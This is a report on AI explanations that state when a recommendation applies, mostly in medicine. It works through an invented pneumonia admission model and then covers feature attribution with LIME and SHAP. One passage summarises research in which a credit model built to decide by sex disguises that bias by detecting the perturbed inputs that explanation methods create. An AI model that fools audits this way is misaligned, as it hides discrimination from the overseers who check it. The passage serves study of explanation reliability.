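# AI explanations that state when a recommendation applies

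## Recommendations, explanations and a small example

Some AI systems that recommend an action also state when the recommendation applies. A hospital system might recommend admitting a patient with pneumonia and add that the advice holds for people aged 65 or over with low blood oxygen. This addition is a *stated condition*, a description of the cases the recommendation supposedly covers. Most work on stated conditions concerns medicine, with some on lending. It is part of a wider field called explainable AI, which aims to explain a model's outputs to the people who rely on it.

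Take a patient of 72 who arrives in an emergency department with pneumonia. The department's software could put the same advice on the doctor's screen in any of these forms:

- Admit.
- Admit. Age +0.35, oxygen saturation +0.35, urea −0.07, confusion −0.07.
- Admit. Applies to patients aged 65 or over with an oxygen saturation under 92%.

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, and a clip on the finger measures it. Urea is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly or the patient is dehydrated.

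With only "Admit", the doctor can either follow the advice or ignore it. The numbers in the longer version are importance scores, which measure how far each fact pushed the output towards admission (plus) or away from it (minus). The doctor can see from them that age and oxygen mattered most, and about equally, but not how low the oxygen has to fall or whether the advice would still hold if the patient were 60. With the stated condition, the doctor can check in a few seconds whether the advice applies to this patient, and do the same for the next one. However, the condition doesn't specify what the software would recommend for the patient of 60.

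### Models, features and explanations

A *trained model* is a program whose rule comes from past cases rather than being written by hand. Developers collect cases with known outcomes, such as the records of several thousand pneumonia patients, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs closely match those outcomes. Each recorded fact that the model uses is a *feature*, such as a patient's age or a bank customer's income or number of missed payments.

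After training, the model is a mathematical function, called the *decision function* and written f, that takes a list of feature values and returns an output. If the patient of 72 has a saturation of 89%, a urea of 5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and no confusion, then x = (72, 89, 5, no) and f(x) = admit. The function gives an output for every possible patient, including people unlike anyone in the developers' data, so in principle the question "when does this model recommend admission?" has an exact answer. In practice, f may contain millions of adjusted numbers. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one could print every number in a neural network and call that an explanation, but nobody could understand it except for trivial problems.

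So researchers build *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure computes after the fact for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. A common method is to feed the model altered versions of the case, record the outputs, and fit a simple description to them. The description may match the model near the cases tried but be wrong further away. According to Sheh and Monteath, the only way to find out where it is wrong is generally to try more cases, and users may be unable to tell a post-hoc explanation from one that comes from the decision process itself, as it does in a rule-based expert system. They think a plausible explanation may be enough for the owner of a household robot that takes the long way round a building, but they want the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance. The true reason seems to matter for hospital admission too.

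Sheh and Monteath also separate explanations that identify which features a model used from explanations that describe how it used them. Importance scores only identify the features. An explanation that describes their use must include information about the decision boundary, meaning the values at which the output changes. A stated condition such as "65 or over and under 92%" at least has the right form for that, whether somebody read it off the model or estimated it from outside. Medical AI mostly offers explanations that only identify features. In *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI for diseases of the gut and liver, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) found that explanations are commonly heatmaps or importance scores, and that researchers rarely test whether clinicians understand them.

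The *region* of a stated condition is the set of all possible cases that satisfy it, including cases nobody has ever met. The region of "65 or over and under 92%" contains many ordinary elderly patients with pneumonia, but also a fit 66-year-old whose finger clip has slipped and reads 80%.

### Drug labels, trials and guidelines

Medicine stated when its recommendations apply long before it used AI. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the label of a newer prescription drug must list its *indications*, the diseases or symptoms for which doctors may properly use it. If the evidence supports the drug only in a subgroup, such as patients with mild disease, the label must describe that limit. If doctors need a particular test to select the right patients, the label must name it. A separate section lists *contraindications*, situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible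 benefit because of factors such as the patient's age, other drugs or other illnesses. This section may include only known hazards, and if there are none, the manufacturer must print "None." The current text in eCFR, the US government's online edition of the rules, still requires both headings.

When a patient falls outside a drug's indication, nobody has shown to the regulator's satisfaction that the drug works for them, whereas a contraindication means there is reason to expect harm. If a line of software reads only "applies to patients aged 65 or over", a doctor with a 60-year-old patient can't tell from it whether the drug is unproven for that patient or expected to harm them.

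Draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), allows a drug label to cover a broader or narrower population than the one studied. Suppose a trial enrolled adults within a certain age range and excluded those taking certain other drugs. If nothing suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in the remaining adults, the label should read "in adults". If instead a trial enrolled everybody and found a benefit only in patients with a particular genetic marker, reviewers may restrict the indication to them. The FDA is much stricter about extending an indication between adults and children, because children can metabolise drugs differently and face different risks. Experts therefore decide whom a label covers partly by judging, case by case, how widely the evidence applies, and they can defend that judgement.

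The trials themselves have entry criteria, and the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls on investigators to list all of them so that readers can judge to whom the results apply. Its worked example is a British shoulder pain trial that took adults with a rotator cuff disorder that had begun within the past six months. The trial excluded people with a history of serious shoulder injury, those who had recently had physiotherapy or a steroid injection for the pain, and those whose doctors were considering surgery. The guideline also calls for a description of the setting, since a result from a specialist hospital may not carry over to a village practice. Investigators often handle entry criteria badly. One analysis that the guideline cites found at least one poorly justified exclusion in 84% of 283 trial reports from prominent journals. In another, 41% of final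 publications contained entry criteria that had not been in the protocol, so readers could not assume that the published criteria were the planned ones.

Explanations should state when a recommendation applies because, as Rothwell (2006) put it in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a trial result has to be relevant to "a definable group of patients" before a clinician can use it. The RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone, a steroid, in people with COVID-19 is a clear example. *A systematic review of corticosteroid treatment for noncritically ill patients with COVID-19* gives the deaths within 28 days for patients who were not on a ventilator, and *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* gives them for patients who were.

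| Patient's state on entering the trial | Died, with dexamethasone | Died, with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| No oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance, so the trial did not prove that dexamethasone harms patients who don't need extra oxygen. But it gave no reason to treat them and a strong reason to treat patients on ventilators, so "Give dexamethasone" would be poor advice without specifying which patients to treat.

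People can also disagree about when a recommendation applies. For steroids in ordinary pneumonia, the review *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* contrasts a 2023 European guideline, which limits them to patients in septic shock, with more recent guidelines from American societies, which recommend them more broadly. In Britain, the guideline *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), suggests considering them in high-severity disease. All of these guidelines state a condition, so a doctor can at least see what the disagreement is about.

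Guidelines on hospital admission work in a similar way. For adults with pneumonia in hospital, NICE's guideline *Pneumonia* (2025) uses the CURB65 score, which gives one point each for confusion, urea over 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or more. At 3 points or more, where the risk of death is above 15%, doctors should consider inpatient care. At 2 points the options include hospital care at home, and at 0 or 1 doctors should consider sending the patient home. The guideline is not mandatory, and doctors have to weigh it alongside the patient's needs and preferences.

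Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argue that this way of working suits clinicians because physicians spend their day classifying. They expect a treatment to work because the patient belongs to a certain group. The authors are sceptical about demanding deeper explanations, which they think clinicians can usually manage without. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit mostly needs to know that the advice is accurate, not the causal story behind it. Yet they concede that accuracy, though it justifies using a system across a whole group of patients, does not reveal its mistakes about an exceptional one. To spot those, the doctor needs to know why the system put the patient in the group. This concession from sceptics is a good argument for stating the conditions under which a recommendation applies.

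A stated condition can still be ambiguous, however, if its terms are not precisely defined. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Even one agreed definition was ambiguous, because "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. CURB65 has a similar but smaller problem. NICE gives the age point at 65 or more, whereas Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, list it as over 65, so a patient aged exactly 65 gets the point only in the NICE version.

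### An invented admission model

Jones and colleagues tested a real set of admission criteria for hospital software on the records of 2,308 patients from seven emergency departments in Utah. Their rule recommends admission if any of these is true: the estimated risk of death within 30 days is at least 5%, the patient has three or more signs from a list for severe pneumonia, or the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes is low. Doctors admitted 58% of these patients, and would have admitted 52% if they had followed the rule strictly. Adjusting the oxygen ratio for Utah's altitude would alone have lowered that to 41%.

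Real rules like this have too many parts to follow by hand. The model below has four features and is invented, for the purpose of comparing methods of explanation on one patient. No hospital uses it, nobody trained it on data, and it is not medical advice. It recommends admission for pneumonia if

(age is 65 or over AND oxygen saturation is under 92%) OR (blood urea is above 7 mmol/L AND the patient is confused).

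It recommends no admission in every other case. Its rule is short enough to read, so it wouldn't normally need an explanation, but this makes it useful for testing explanation methods. With a real neural network, nobody knows the exact answer, so it is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Here one can pretend that the rule is hidden, apply a method that uses only inputs and outputs, and compare the result with the actual rule.

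The patient introduced at the start is 72 years old, has a saturation of 89% and a urea of 5, and is not confused. They meet both tests in the first bracket and neither in the second. Only one bracket has to be satisfied, so the model outputs "admit".

Existing scores could lead to different decisions for this patient. If breathing rate and blood pressure are unremarkable, the patient scores 1 on CURB65, for age, which suggests discharge home. NICE allows doctors to use their judgement, however, and a saturation of 89% would be a good reason to do so. A-DROP, a Japanese score that Jones and colleagues used for comparison, counts low oxygen, unlike CURB65, and adds a point for age from 70 in men and 75 in women. Under the same assumptions, a man with these readings would score 2, enough for admission, and a woman would score 1.

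We can simplify the calculations further by assuming that each of the four tests has a yes-or-no result, that each result is yes with probability one half, and that the results are independent. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely types of patient. These assumptions make the arithmetic exact, but they don't hold for real patients, since someone very ill will often fail several tests together.

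| | Urea above 7 and confused | Urea above 7 only | Confused only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **65 or over and saturation under 92%** | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| **65 or over only** | Admit | No | No | No |
| **Saturation under 92% only** | Admit | No | No | No |
| **Neither** | Admit | No | No | No |

The first bracket of the rule covers the four types in the top row, and the second covers the four in the left column. One type satisfies both, so the model admits 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 16 types, or about 44% of patients. The 72-year-old patient is in the top right cell.

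## Four claims a stated condition can make

The word "applies" is ambiguous in a condition such as "Applies to patients aged 65 or over with an oxygen saturation under 92%". The developers may mean only that their model recommends admission for everyone who fits the description. A doctor may take them to mean that their data contained plenty of such patients, that the advice is usually right for them, or that they do better in hospital. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. The names in the table are this report's own, not standard terms. R stands for the region and f for the decision function.

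| Claim | Exact meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same-output | f gives the same output for every case in R | The model itself: a proof about f, or many trial inputs from R |
| Data-support | The developers built f from enough cases like those in R | The training records |
| Accuracy | Among real cases in R, the output is correct at a stated rate | New cases from R with known outcomes |
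| Benefit | People in R do better on average if doctors follow the output than if they don't | A comparison between following and not following it, ideally a randomised trial |

Developers can check the same-output claim without any patients, because it concerns only the program. They often weaken it to, say, 95% of the cases in R, and whether it is true then depends on which cases occur. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of software that recognises animals. An explanation of its outputs can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

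The other claims also need to be defined. For data support, the terms to define are "enough" and "like". For accuracy, the term is "correct", since a recommendation isn't true or false in the way a diagnosis is. "Admit" might count as correct if the patient went on to need treatment that only a hospital can give. A claim of benefit has to specify the alternative, because following the software could be better than sending everyone home and still worse than letting doctors decide without it.

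### How one claim can hold without the next

The invented admission model recommends admission for everyone in the region "65 or over and under 92%", including a 110-year-old with a saturation of 60%. The same-output claim is therefore true, although nobody used any data to build the model. Real models have the same problem in a milder form. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which helps doctors decide whether to admit people with bleeding in the gut, has only nine inputs, but these allow more than 5,000 combinations, and the score gives a number for every one. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 emergency patients into groups with identical inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a few people.

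Plenty of data doesn't make a model accurate either. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing, oxygen saturation and other vital signs. A total of 5 or more should prompt a review of the patient. NEWS was developed from admissions to a Portsmouth hospital and has since been tested extensively. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, applied it to 6.2 million sets of readings from 251,266 admissions. Depending on the group of patients, only 2.5% to 5% of the readings that scored 5 or more were followed by a death in hospital within 24 hours. Software that printed "will die within a day" for every such reading would be wrong at least 95% of the time.

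Hospitals don't use NEWS that way. A review takes little effort, so staff may reasonably accept 20 to 40 alarms for each one that precedes a death. So a recommendation can be worth following even if the prediction behind it is usually wrong.

The reverse case, where a model predicts well but doctors harm patients by acting on it, is more worrying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives the treatment only to those with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong people.

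In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months when the centre treated everyone. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group but accounts for half of the survivors in the fast group. Under the new policy, six-month survival stays at 60% in the slow group and falls to 20% in the fast group. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because withholding radiotherapy lowered survival in the group it had predicted would do worse.

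Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment, and it occurs in their simulations without extreme treatment effects. They also prove that if a model's risk figures are right both before and after doctors start acting on them, then acting on them did not change the pattern of outcomes, so the model was useless for making decisions. For example, a model that helps doctors prevent heart attacks in high-risk patients should look less accurate once they start using it.

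Results from real hospitals are less dramatic. *Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury* reports that electronic alerts for acute kidney injury have acceptable accuracy. It cites one study in which the alerts reduced kidney injuries and deaths in hospital, and another, with 6,030 patients, that found no reduction in the main outcome and effects that varied between centres.

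### A patient with chronic lung disease

Suppose a second patient arrives with pneumonia and the same readings as the first: 72 years old, a saturation of 89%, a urea of 5 and no confusion. This patient also has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, and their saturation is usually about 89%. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* lists the British Thoracic Society's targets as 94–98% for most patients and 88–92% for those at risk of hypercapnia, a build-up of carbon dioxide in the blood. If the second patient is in that group, 89% is on target for them, although it is a warning sign for the first patient. The model recommends admission for both because COPD isn't one of its features.

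The same-output claim holds, since f(72, 89, 5, no) = admit whoever the patient is. Data support is harder to judge. The model is invented and has no training data, but suppose developers had trained it on data from several thousand people with pneumonia, hundreds of whom might have had similar readings. Whether those people were "like" the second patient depends on how many had COPD. If the developers never recorded COPD, they can't tell.

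The accuracy claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose that of 1,000 patients in the region, 900 don't have COPD and admission is correct for 90% of them, while it is correct for only 30% of the 100 who do. The developers can truthfully state an accuracy of 84%, because 810 + 30 = 840. But for the second patient the relevant figure is 30%. The benefit claim may likewise hold on average across the region and fail for this patient, who would go into hospital over a reading that is normal for them. (Pneumonia is also more dangerous for people with COPD, so the doctor might well admit them anyway, but not because of the 89%.)

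No condition written in the model's own features can exclude the second patient without excluding the first. Those features are age, saturation, urea and confusion, and the two patients have the same values for all of them, so they both meet any such condition or both fail it. Changing "under 92%" to "under 88%" would exclude both patients, including the first, whom the doctor should worry about. Better training wouldn't help, because no function can distinguish patients whose inputs are identical, as Alur and colleagues note. Studying f alone wouldn't reveal the problem either.

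The developers could add the diagnosis as a feature and retrain the model, or they could leave the model alone and add a line such as "not for patients whose usual saturation is under 92%", like a contraindication on a drug label. Either way, somebody has to think of the exception beforehand. Otherwise the doctor has to catch it, and doctors seem to catch some. Alur and colleagues found that for most values of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, doctors' decisions to admit still predicted which patients with the same score would have an adverse event. The evidence is weaker for patients with identical inputs, because those groups are small.

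The makers of NEWS faced this problem. The score gives points for any saturation of 95% or less, so people with COPD may collect points on an ordinary day. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2, which has a second saturation scale for patients with, or at risk of, type II respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up. On this scale, low saturation earns points only below 88%. The choice of scale depends on information outside the vital signs. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, for instance, used the second scale for readings labelled "Chronic Respiratory Disease".

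The exception makes clinical sense, but Pimentel and colleagues found that it made predictions of death slightly worse. They measured how often a reading from the 24 hours before a death scored higher than another reading. Among 48,898 admissions of patients at risk of type II failure, this fell from 88.1% with NEWS to 86.0% with NEWS2. The label may be too crude, since even among admissions with documented type II failure, 77% included at least one saturation above 92% without extra oxygen. But *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes a study of 2,600 emergency patients with COPD in which predictions were best when the second scale was used for all of them. The new scale was also partly meant to stop staff giving these patients too much oxygen. That is a benefit claim, which a study of how well the score predicts death can't settle.

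### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is *sufficient* for an output if every case that satisfies the condition gets that output. It is *necessary* if every case that gets the output satisfies the condition. The same-output claim is only a claim of sufficiency. In the invented model, "65 or over and under 92%" is sufficient for "admit" but not necessary, because the model also recommends admission for a confused 40-year-old with a urea of 9.

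Conditions can also be partly sufficient or partly necessary. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure sufficiency as the share of cases satisfying the condition that get the output, and necessity as the share of cases with the output that satisfy the condition. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, use a combined score. They multiply the share of cases inside the region that get the output by the share of cases outside it that don't. These are the results for the 16 equally likely types of patient:

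| Condition for "admit" | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over and under 92% | 4/4 = 100% | 4/7 = 57% | 4/4 × 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 65 or over | 5/8 = 63% | 5/7 = 71% | 5/8 × 6/8 = 0.47 |
| Under 92% or urea above 7 | 7/12 = 58% | 7/7 = 100% | 7/12 × 4/4 = 0.58 |
| The model's full rule | 7/7 = 100% | 7/7 = 100% | 7/7 × 9/9 = 1 |

In logic, "every case with the output satisfies the condition" and "no case outside the condition gets the output" are equivalent. Watson and colleagues point out that the corresponding probabilities can differ. In the top row, the condition covers 57% of the types that get "admit", and 75% of the types outside it don't get "admit". Two developers could therefore correctly report different figures for the "necessity" of the same condition.

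Chen and colleagues complain that rule explanations usually leave open what happens outside the region. Their method searches for regions with a high combined score. They don't try to recover the model's full rule, because in a neural network the exact set of inputs that leads to an output is usually too irregular to interpret.

### Counterfactuals, semifactuals and other neighbours

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a changed version of the case that would get a different output, usually one as close to the original as possible. For the first patient, "the model would not recommend admission if saturation were 92%" is a counterfactual, and so is "the model would not recommend admission if the patient were 64". Which is closer to the original case depends on how one weighs 3 percentage points of saturation against 8 years of age.

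A counterfactual shows the output at only one point on the other side of the boundary, but people tend to infer much more from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. The lender rejects her and suggests raising her balance to $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the explanation doesn't guarantee that $14,000 will be enough for a 34-year-old, or even that $15,000 would be as good as $14,000.

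A *semifactual explanation* is an "even if" statement about changes that would leave the output the same. The first patient would get "admit" even if their urea were 12. In a sample explanation for another rejected applicant, Günther and colleagues wrote that housing and other possible credits "do not influence the prediction", so the decision would be the same even if the applicant moved house.

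A sufficient condition implies many semifactuals, since the output would stay the same for any other case that meets the condition. A list of separate semifactuals is weaker, because changes that each leave the output the same may alter it when combined. For a confused 72-year-old with a saturation of 89% and a urea of 9, the model would recommend admission even if the patient were 60, and even if the urea were 5, but not if both were true.

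A confidence score, such as "admit, 90%", concerns one patient, and the doctor can't tell from it which other patients would get the same advice. A statement of intended use, such as "for adults with pneumonia in emergency departments", describes a group, but it stays the same whether the output is "admit" or "don't admit", whereas a stated condition belongs to a particular recommendation.

### Whether a useful explanation has to state its scope

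The best argument that it does comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, together with their later work on loan applicants. It goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation is useful only if people can learn something from it about the model beyond the output they have already seen.
2. What they want to learn concerns other cases, such as the next patient or the same applicant in two years.
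3. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, an explanation of one output is compatible with any outputs elsewhere.
4. People who receive an explanation usually can't tell how complex the model is.
5. So a useful explanation has to include the range of cases for which it holds.

The claim about complexity is the surprising one, and Günther and colleagues prove a version of it. Suppose a user knows only that f belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees. Seeing one output rules out the functions that disagree with it. An explanation is *informative* if it has some chance of ruling out more combinations of outputs, over a random sample of other cases, than the one output does alone. Counterfactuals are not informative if f could be any differentiable function. Importance scores from SHAP, a popular method, are not informative if f could be any decision tree. Both become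 informative with enough background knowledge, such as knowing that the output can't change too quickly or that the tree has few levels.

The invented model roughly illustrates the difference between a counterfactual and a stated condition. Suppose a doctor knows that the model uses only the four yes-or-no tests, but not how it uses them. The 16 types of patient allow 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules, and 32,768 remain once the doctor has seen "admit" for one type. A counterfactual gives the output for one more type, which leaves 16,384 rules. The stated condition "65 or over and under 92%" gives it for three more types instead of one, which leaves 4,096. Now suppose the doctor doesn't know about the four tests, and the model could treat every exact age and saturation differently. The counterfactual then gives the output only for one exact set of readings, which the next patient will almost certainly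 not have, while the stated condition still gives it for everyone who meets the condition.

The argument is a little too strong, however. Günther and colleagues prove that *anchors*, if-then rules that hold for a stated share of a region, are also uninformative for unrestricted decision trees, even though they state a scope. They are uninformative because the definition considers which outputs are possible, not which are likely. If a rule holds for 95% of a region, a complex enough tree could have its exceptions exactly where the next few patients fall. But a doctor whose patients come more or less at random from that region can still expect the rule to hold 19 times out of 20, which seems useful. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that people who don't know how complex the model is need to know where an explanation holds and how often. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that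 the scope of importance scores is sometimes unspecified.

Some people think doctors don't need explanations at all, with or without a stated scope. Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) calls this the Validation View. On this view, clinicians are justified in using a black-box system if it has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and devices must pass. Its supporters point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because randomised trials show they work. They also distrust explanations. A heatmap of a lung scan shows where the model found something important but not what it was, and clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves.

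Holm rejects the Validation View for decisions that patients and clinicians make together, but accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions. Suppose a validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but can't explain why this operation should work better than the alternatives, so she can't properly weigh the advice against what matters to her. Holm's argument seems right, but it supports giving reasons rather than stating a scope, because telling her that she belongs to the group for whom the system recommends surgery would not give her much of a reason either.

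The comparison with drugs supports stated conditions more than it undermines them. Drugs come with indications and contraindications, so anyone who wants to treat AI systems like drugs should want to know which patients the validation covered. The supporters Holm quotes ask for testing "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" and for evidence that patients' outcomes improve. So the Validation View gives no reason to drop the accuracy and benefit claims, and at most makes the same-output claim unnecessary.

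Even the same-output claim can help where validation doesn't. If the screen shows only "Admit" and an accuracy of 84%, the doctor treating the patient with COPD has no reason to question the recommendation. If it shows "65 or over and under 92%", the doctor can see that the recommendation depends on low oxygen saturation, remember that 89% is normal for this patient, and look for a better reason to admit them.

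## Feature attribution and its known shortcomings

The importance scores on the doctor's screen, such as +0.35 for age and −0.07 for urea, are a kind of post-hoc explanation called *feature attribution*. They are the main alternative to stated conditions in medical AI, so the case for stated conditions depends partly on what a doctor can learn from the scores.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dates from 2016. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the program makes many altered copies of a case by adding random noise to its feature values, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the features, g, that comes close to the model's outputs. The best g is the one that minimises

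Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies x′. The factor π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original case, so the fit matters most there. Ω(g) is the number of features with a non-zero weight, which keeps the explanation short. The weights in g are the scores.

SHAP followed in 2017 and is now the best-known method. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from the game theory of the 1950s and divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the model's output is what they divide. The score of feature i is

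φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where

- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that doesn't include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and "!" means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 and 0! = 1.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep this patient's values and the others vary.
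- v(S ∪ {i}) is the same average with feature i fixed as well.

If we learn the patient's facts one at a time, in random order, and update the average output after each, then φᵢ is the average shift that feature i causes over all possible orders. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the shift from learning feature i when S is already known.

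The formula is the only way of dividing the total that meets the requirements Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Features that always make the same difference must get the same score, a feature that never makes a difference must get zero, and when two games are added together, their scores must add up too. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have called this last requirement "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

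### The scores for the invented patient

To apply SHAP to the invented admission model, count "admit" as 1 and "don't admit" as 0, and treat the four tests as yes-or-no features with 16 equally likely types of patient. The 72-year-old passes the tests for age and saturation and fails those for urea and confusion. These are the averages:

| Facts fixed at this patient's values | Average output v(S) |
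|---|---|
| None | 7/16 |
| Age only, or saturation only | 10/16 |
| Urea, confusion or both | 4/16 |
| Either age or saturation, plus urea, confusion or both | 8/16 |
| Age and saturation, with or without the others | 16/16 |

The score for age comes from the eight sets of facts that one could know before learning the age:

| Already known | Weight of each set | Shift on learning the age |
|---|---|---|
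| Nothing | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Saturation | 1/12 | 6/16 |
| Urea, or confusion | 1/12 | 4/16 |
| Urea and confusion | 1/12 | 4/16 |
| Saturation and urea, or saturation and confusion | 1/12 | 8/16 |
| All three | 1/4 | 8/16 |

Multiplying each shift by its weight and summing gives age a score of 67/192, or about +0.349. Saturation has the same score by symmetry. For urea, only three sets produce a shift: nothing known (−3/16), age alone (−2/16) and saturation alone (−2/16). The weighted total is −13/192, or about −0.068, and confusion has the same score. The four scores add up to 9/16, the difference between the average output of 7/16 and this patient's output of 1.

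Once the age and saturation are known, urea and confusion can't change the output at all. The −0.068 comes entirely from orders in which one learns the urea before knowing both age and saturation, and the doctor knows both. So although all the scores are correct, a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, from the negative ones that this patient's normal urea is a reason against admission.

The next patient might be 60, with the same other readings. The doctor might start from the average of 0.44, add 0.35 for saturation, subtract 0.07 twice and get 0.65, which looks like a fairly clear "admit", but the model recommends no admission. The scores don't show that age and saturation only count together, whereas the condition "65 or over and under 92%" does.

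### Methods that disagree

A simpler way to score features is to change one test at a time and see whether the output changes. For the first patient, this gives 1 for age, 1 for saturation and 0 for the other two. A confused 72-year-old with a saturation of 89% and a urea of 9 satisfies both brackets of the rule, so no single change would alter the recommendation and every feature scores 0. SHAP gives each feature 0.14. Both calculations are correct because they measure different things, but a doctor who saw both would reasonably wonder which to believe.

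Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that explanation methods often disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether a risk score labelled them likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be worse for neural networks than for simpler models, and worse for text than for tables. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of a picture, but methods that scored single pixels often showed almost no agreement.

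When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that the explanation methods agree more, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

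### Impossible patients and duplicate features

The definition of v(S) does not specify how the other features should vary. Kumar and colleagues distinguish two ways to vary them, and both cause problems when features are related. In the invented example, both give the same scores because the four tests are independent.

One way to compute feature attributions is to vary some features without regard to the values of those held fixed. Suppose a model uses a patient's height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. Varying the weight while holding the other two fixed creates patients who can't exist. The training data contains no one like them, so the model's outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, yet these outputs go into the average used to compute real patients' attribution scores.

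Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They wrote a credit model that decided purely on the applicant's sex, and put it inside a second program trained to distinguish real applicants from the altered copies that explanation methods create. The program gave real applicants the sexist decision and gave altered copies a decision based on loan payments as a share of income. LIME then ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. With a model that used only race to label COMPAS defendants, the disguise removed race from first place in 100% of cases for LIME and 84% for SHAP. However, the version that fooled SHAP on the credit data matched the original sexist decisions for only 80% of applicants.

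The other answer is to average only over realistic cases, meaning those that occur together with the fixed values. The scores then depend on which features one chooses to list. Suppose the hospital records saturation twice, from two finger clips that always agree, and counts both readings as features. Every patient gets the same recommendation as before, but the first patient's scores change:

| Feature | One saturation reading | Two identical readings |
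|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.349 | +0.388 |
| Saturation | +0.349 | +0.148 for each reading |
| Urea | −0.068 | −0.060 |
| Confusion | −0.068 | −0.060 |

Age now looks more than twice as important as either saturation reading, and the two readings together are given less importance than the single one was. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless feature perfectly matches a sensitive one such as race, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures.

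More recent work suggests that a better formula won't solve this. If two features carry nearly the same information, developers can usually train equally accurate models that rely on one or the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the equally good models, and complete. For example, if one model relies on age and the other on saturation, a ranking that puts each model's own feature first isn't stable, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The core of the proof is a four-line contradiction, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

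### Scores for features that don't matter

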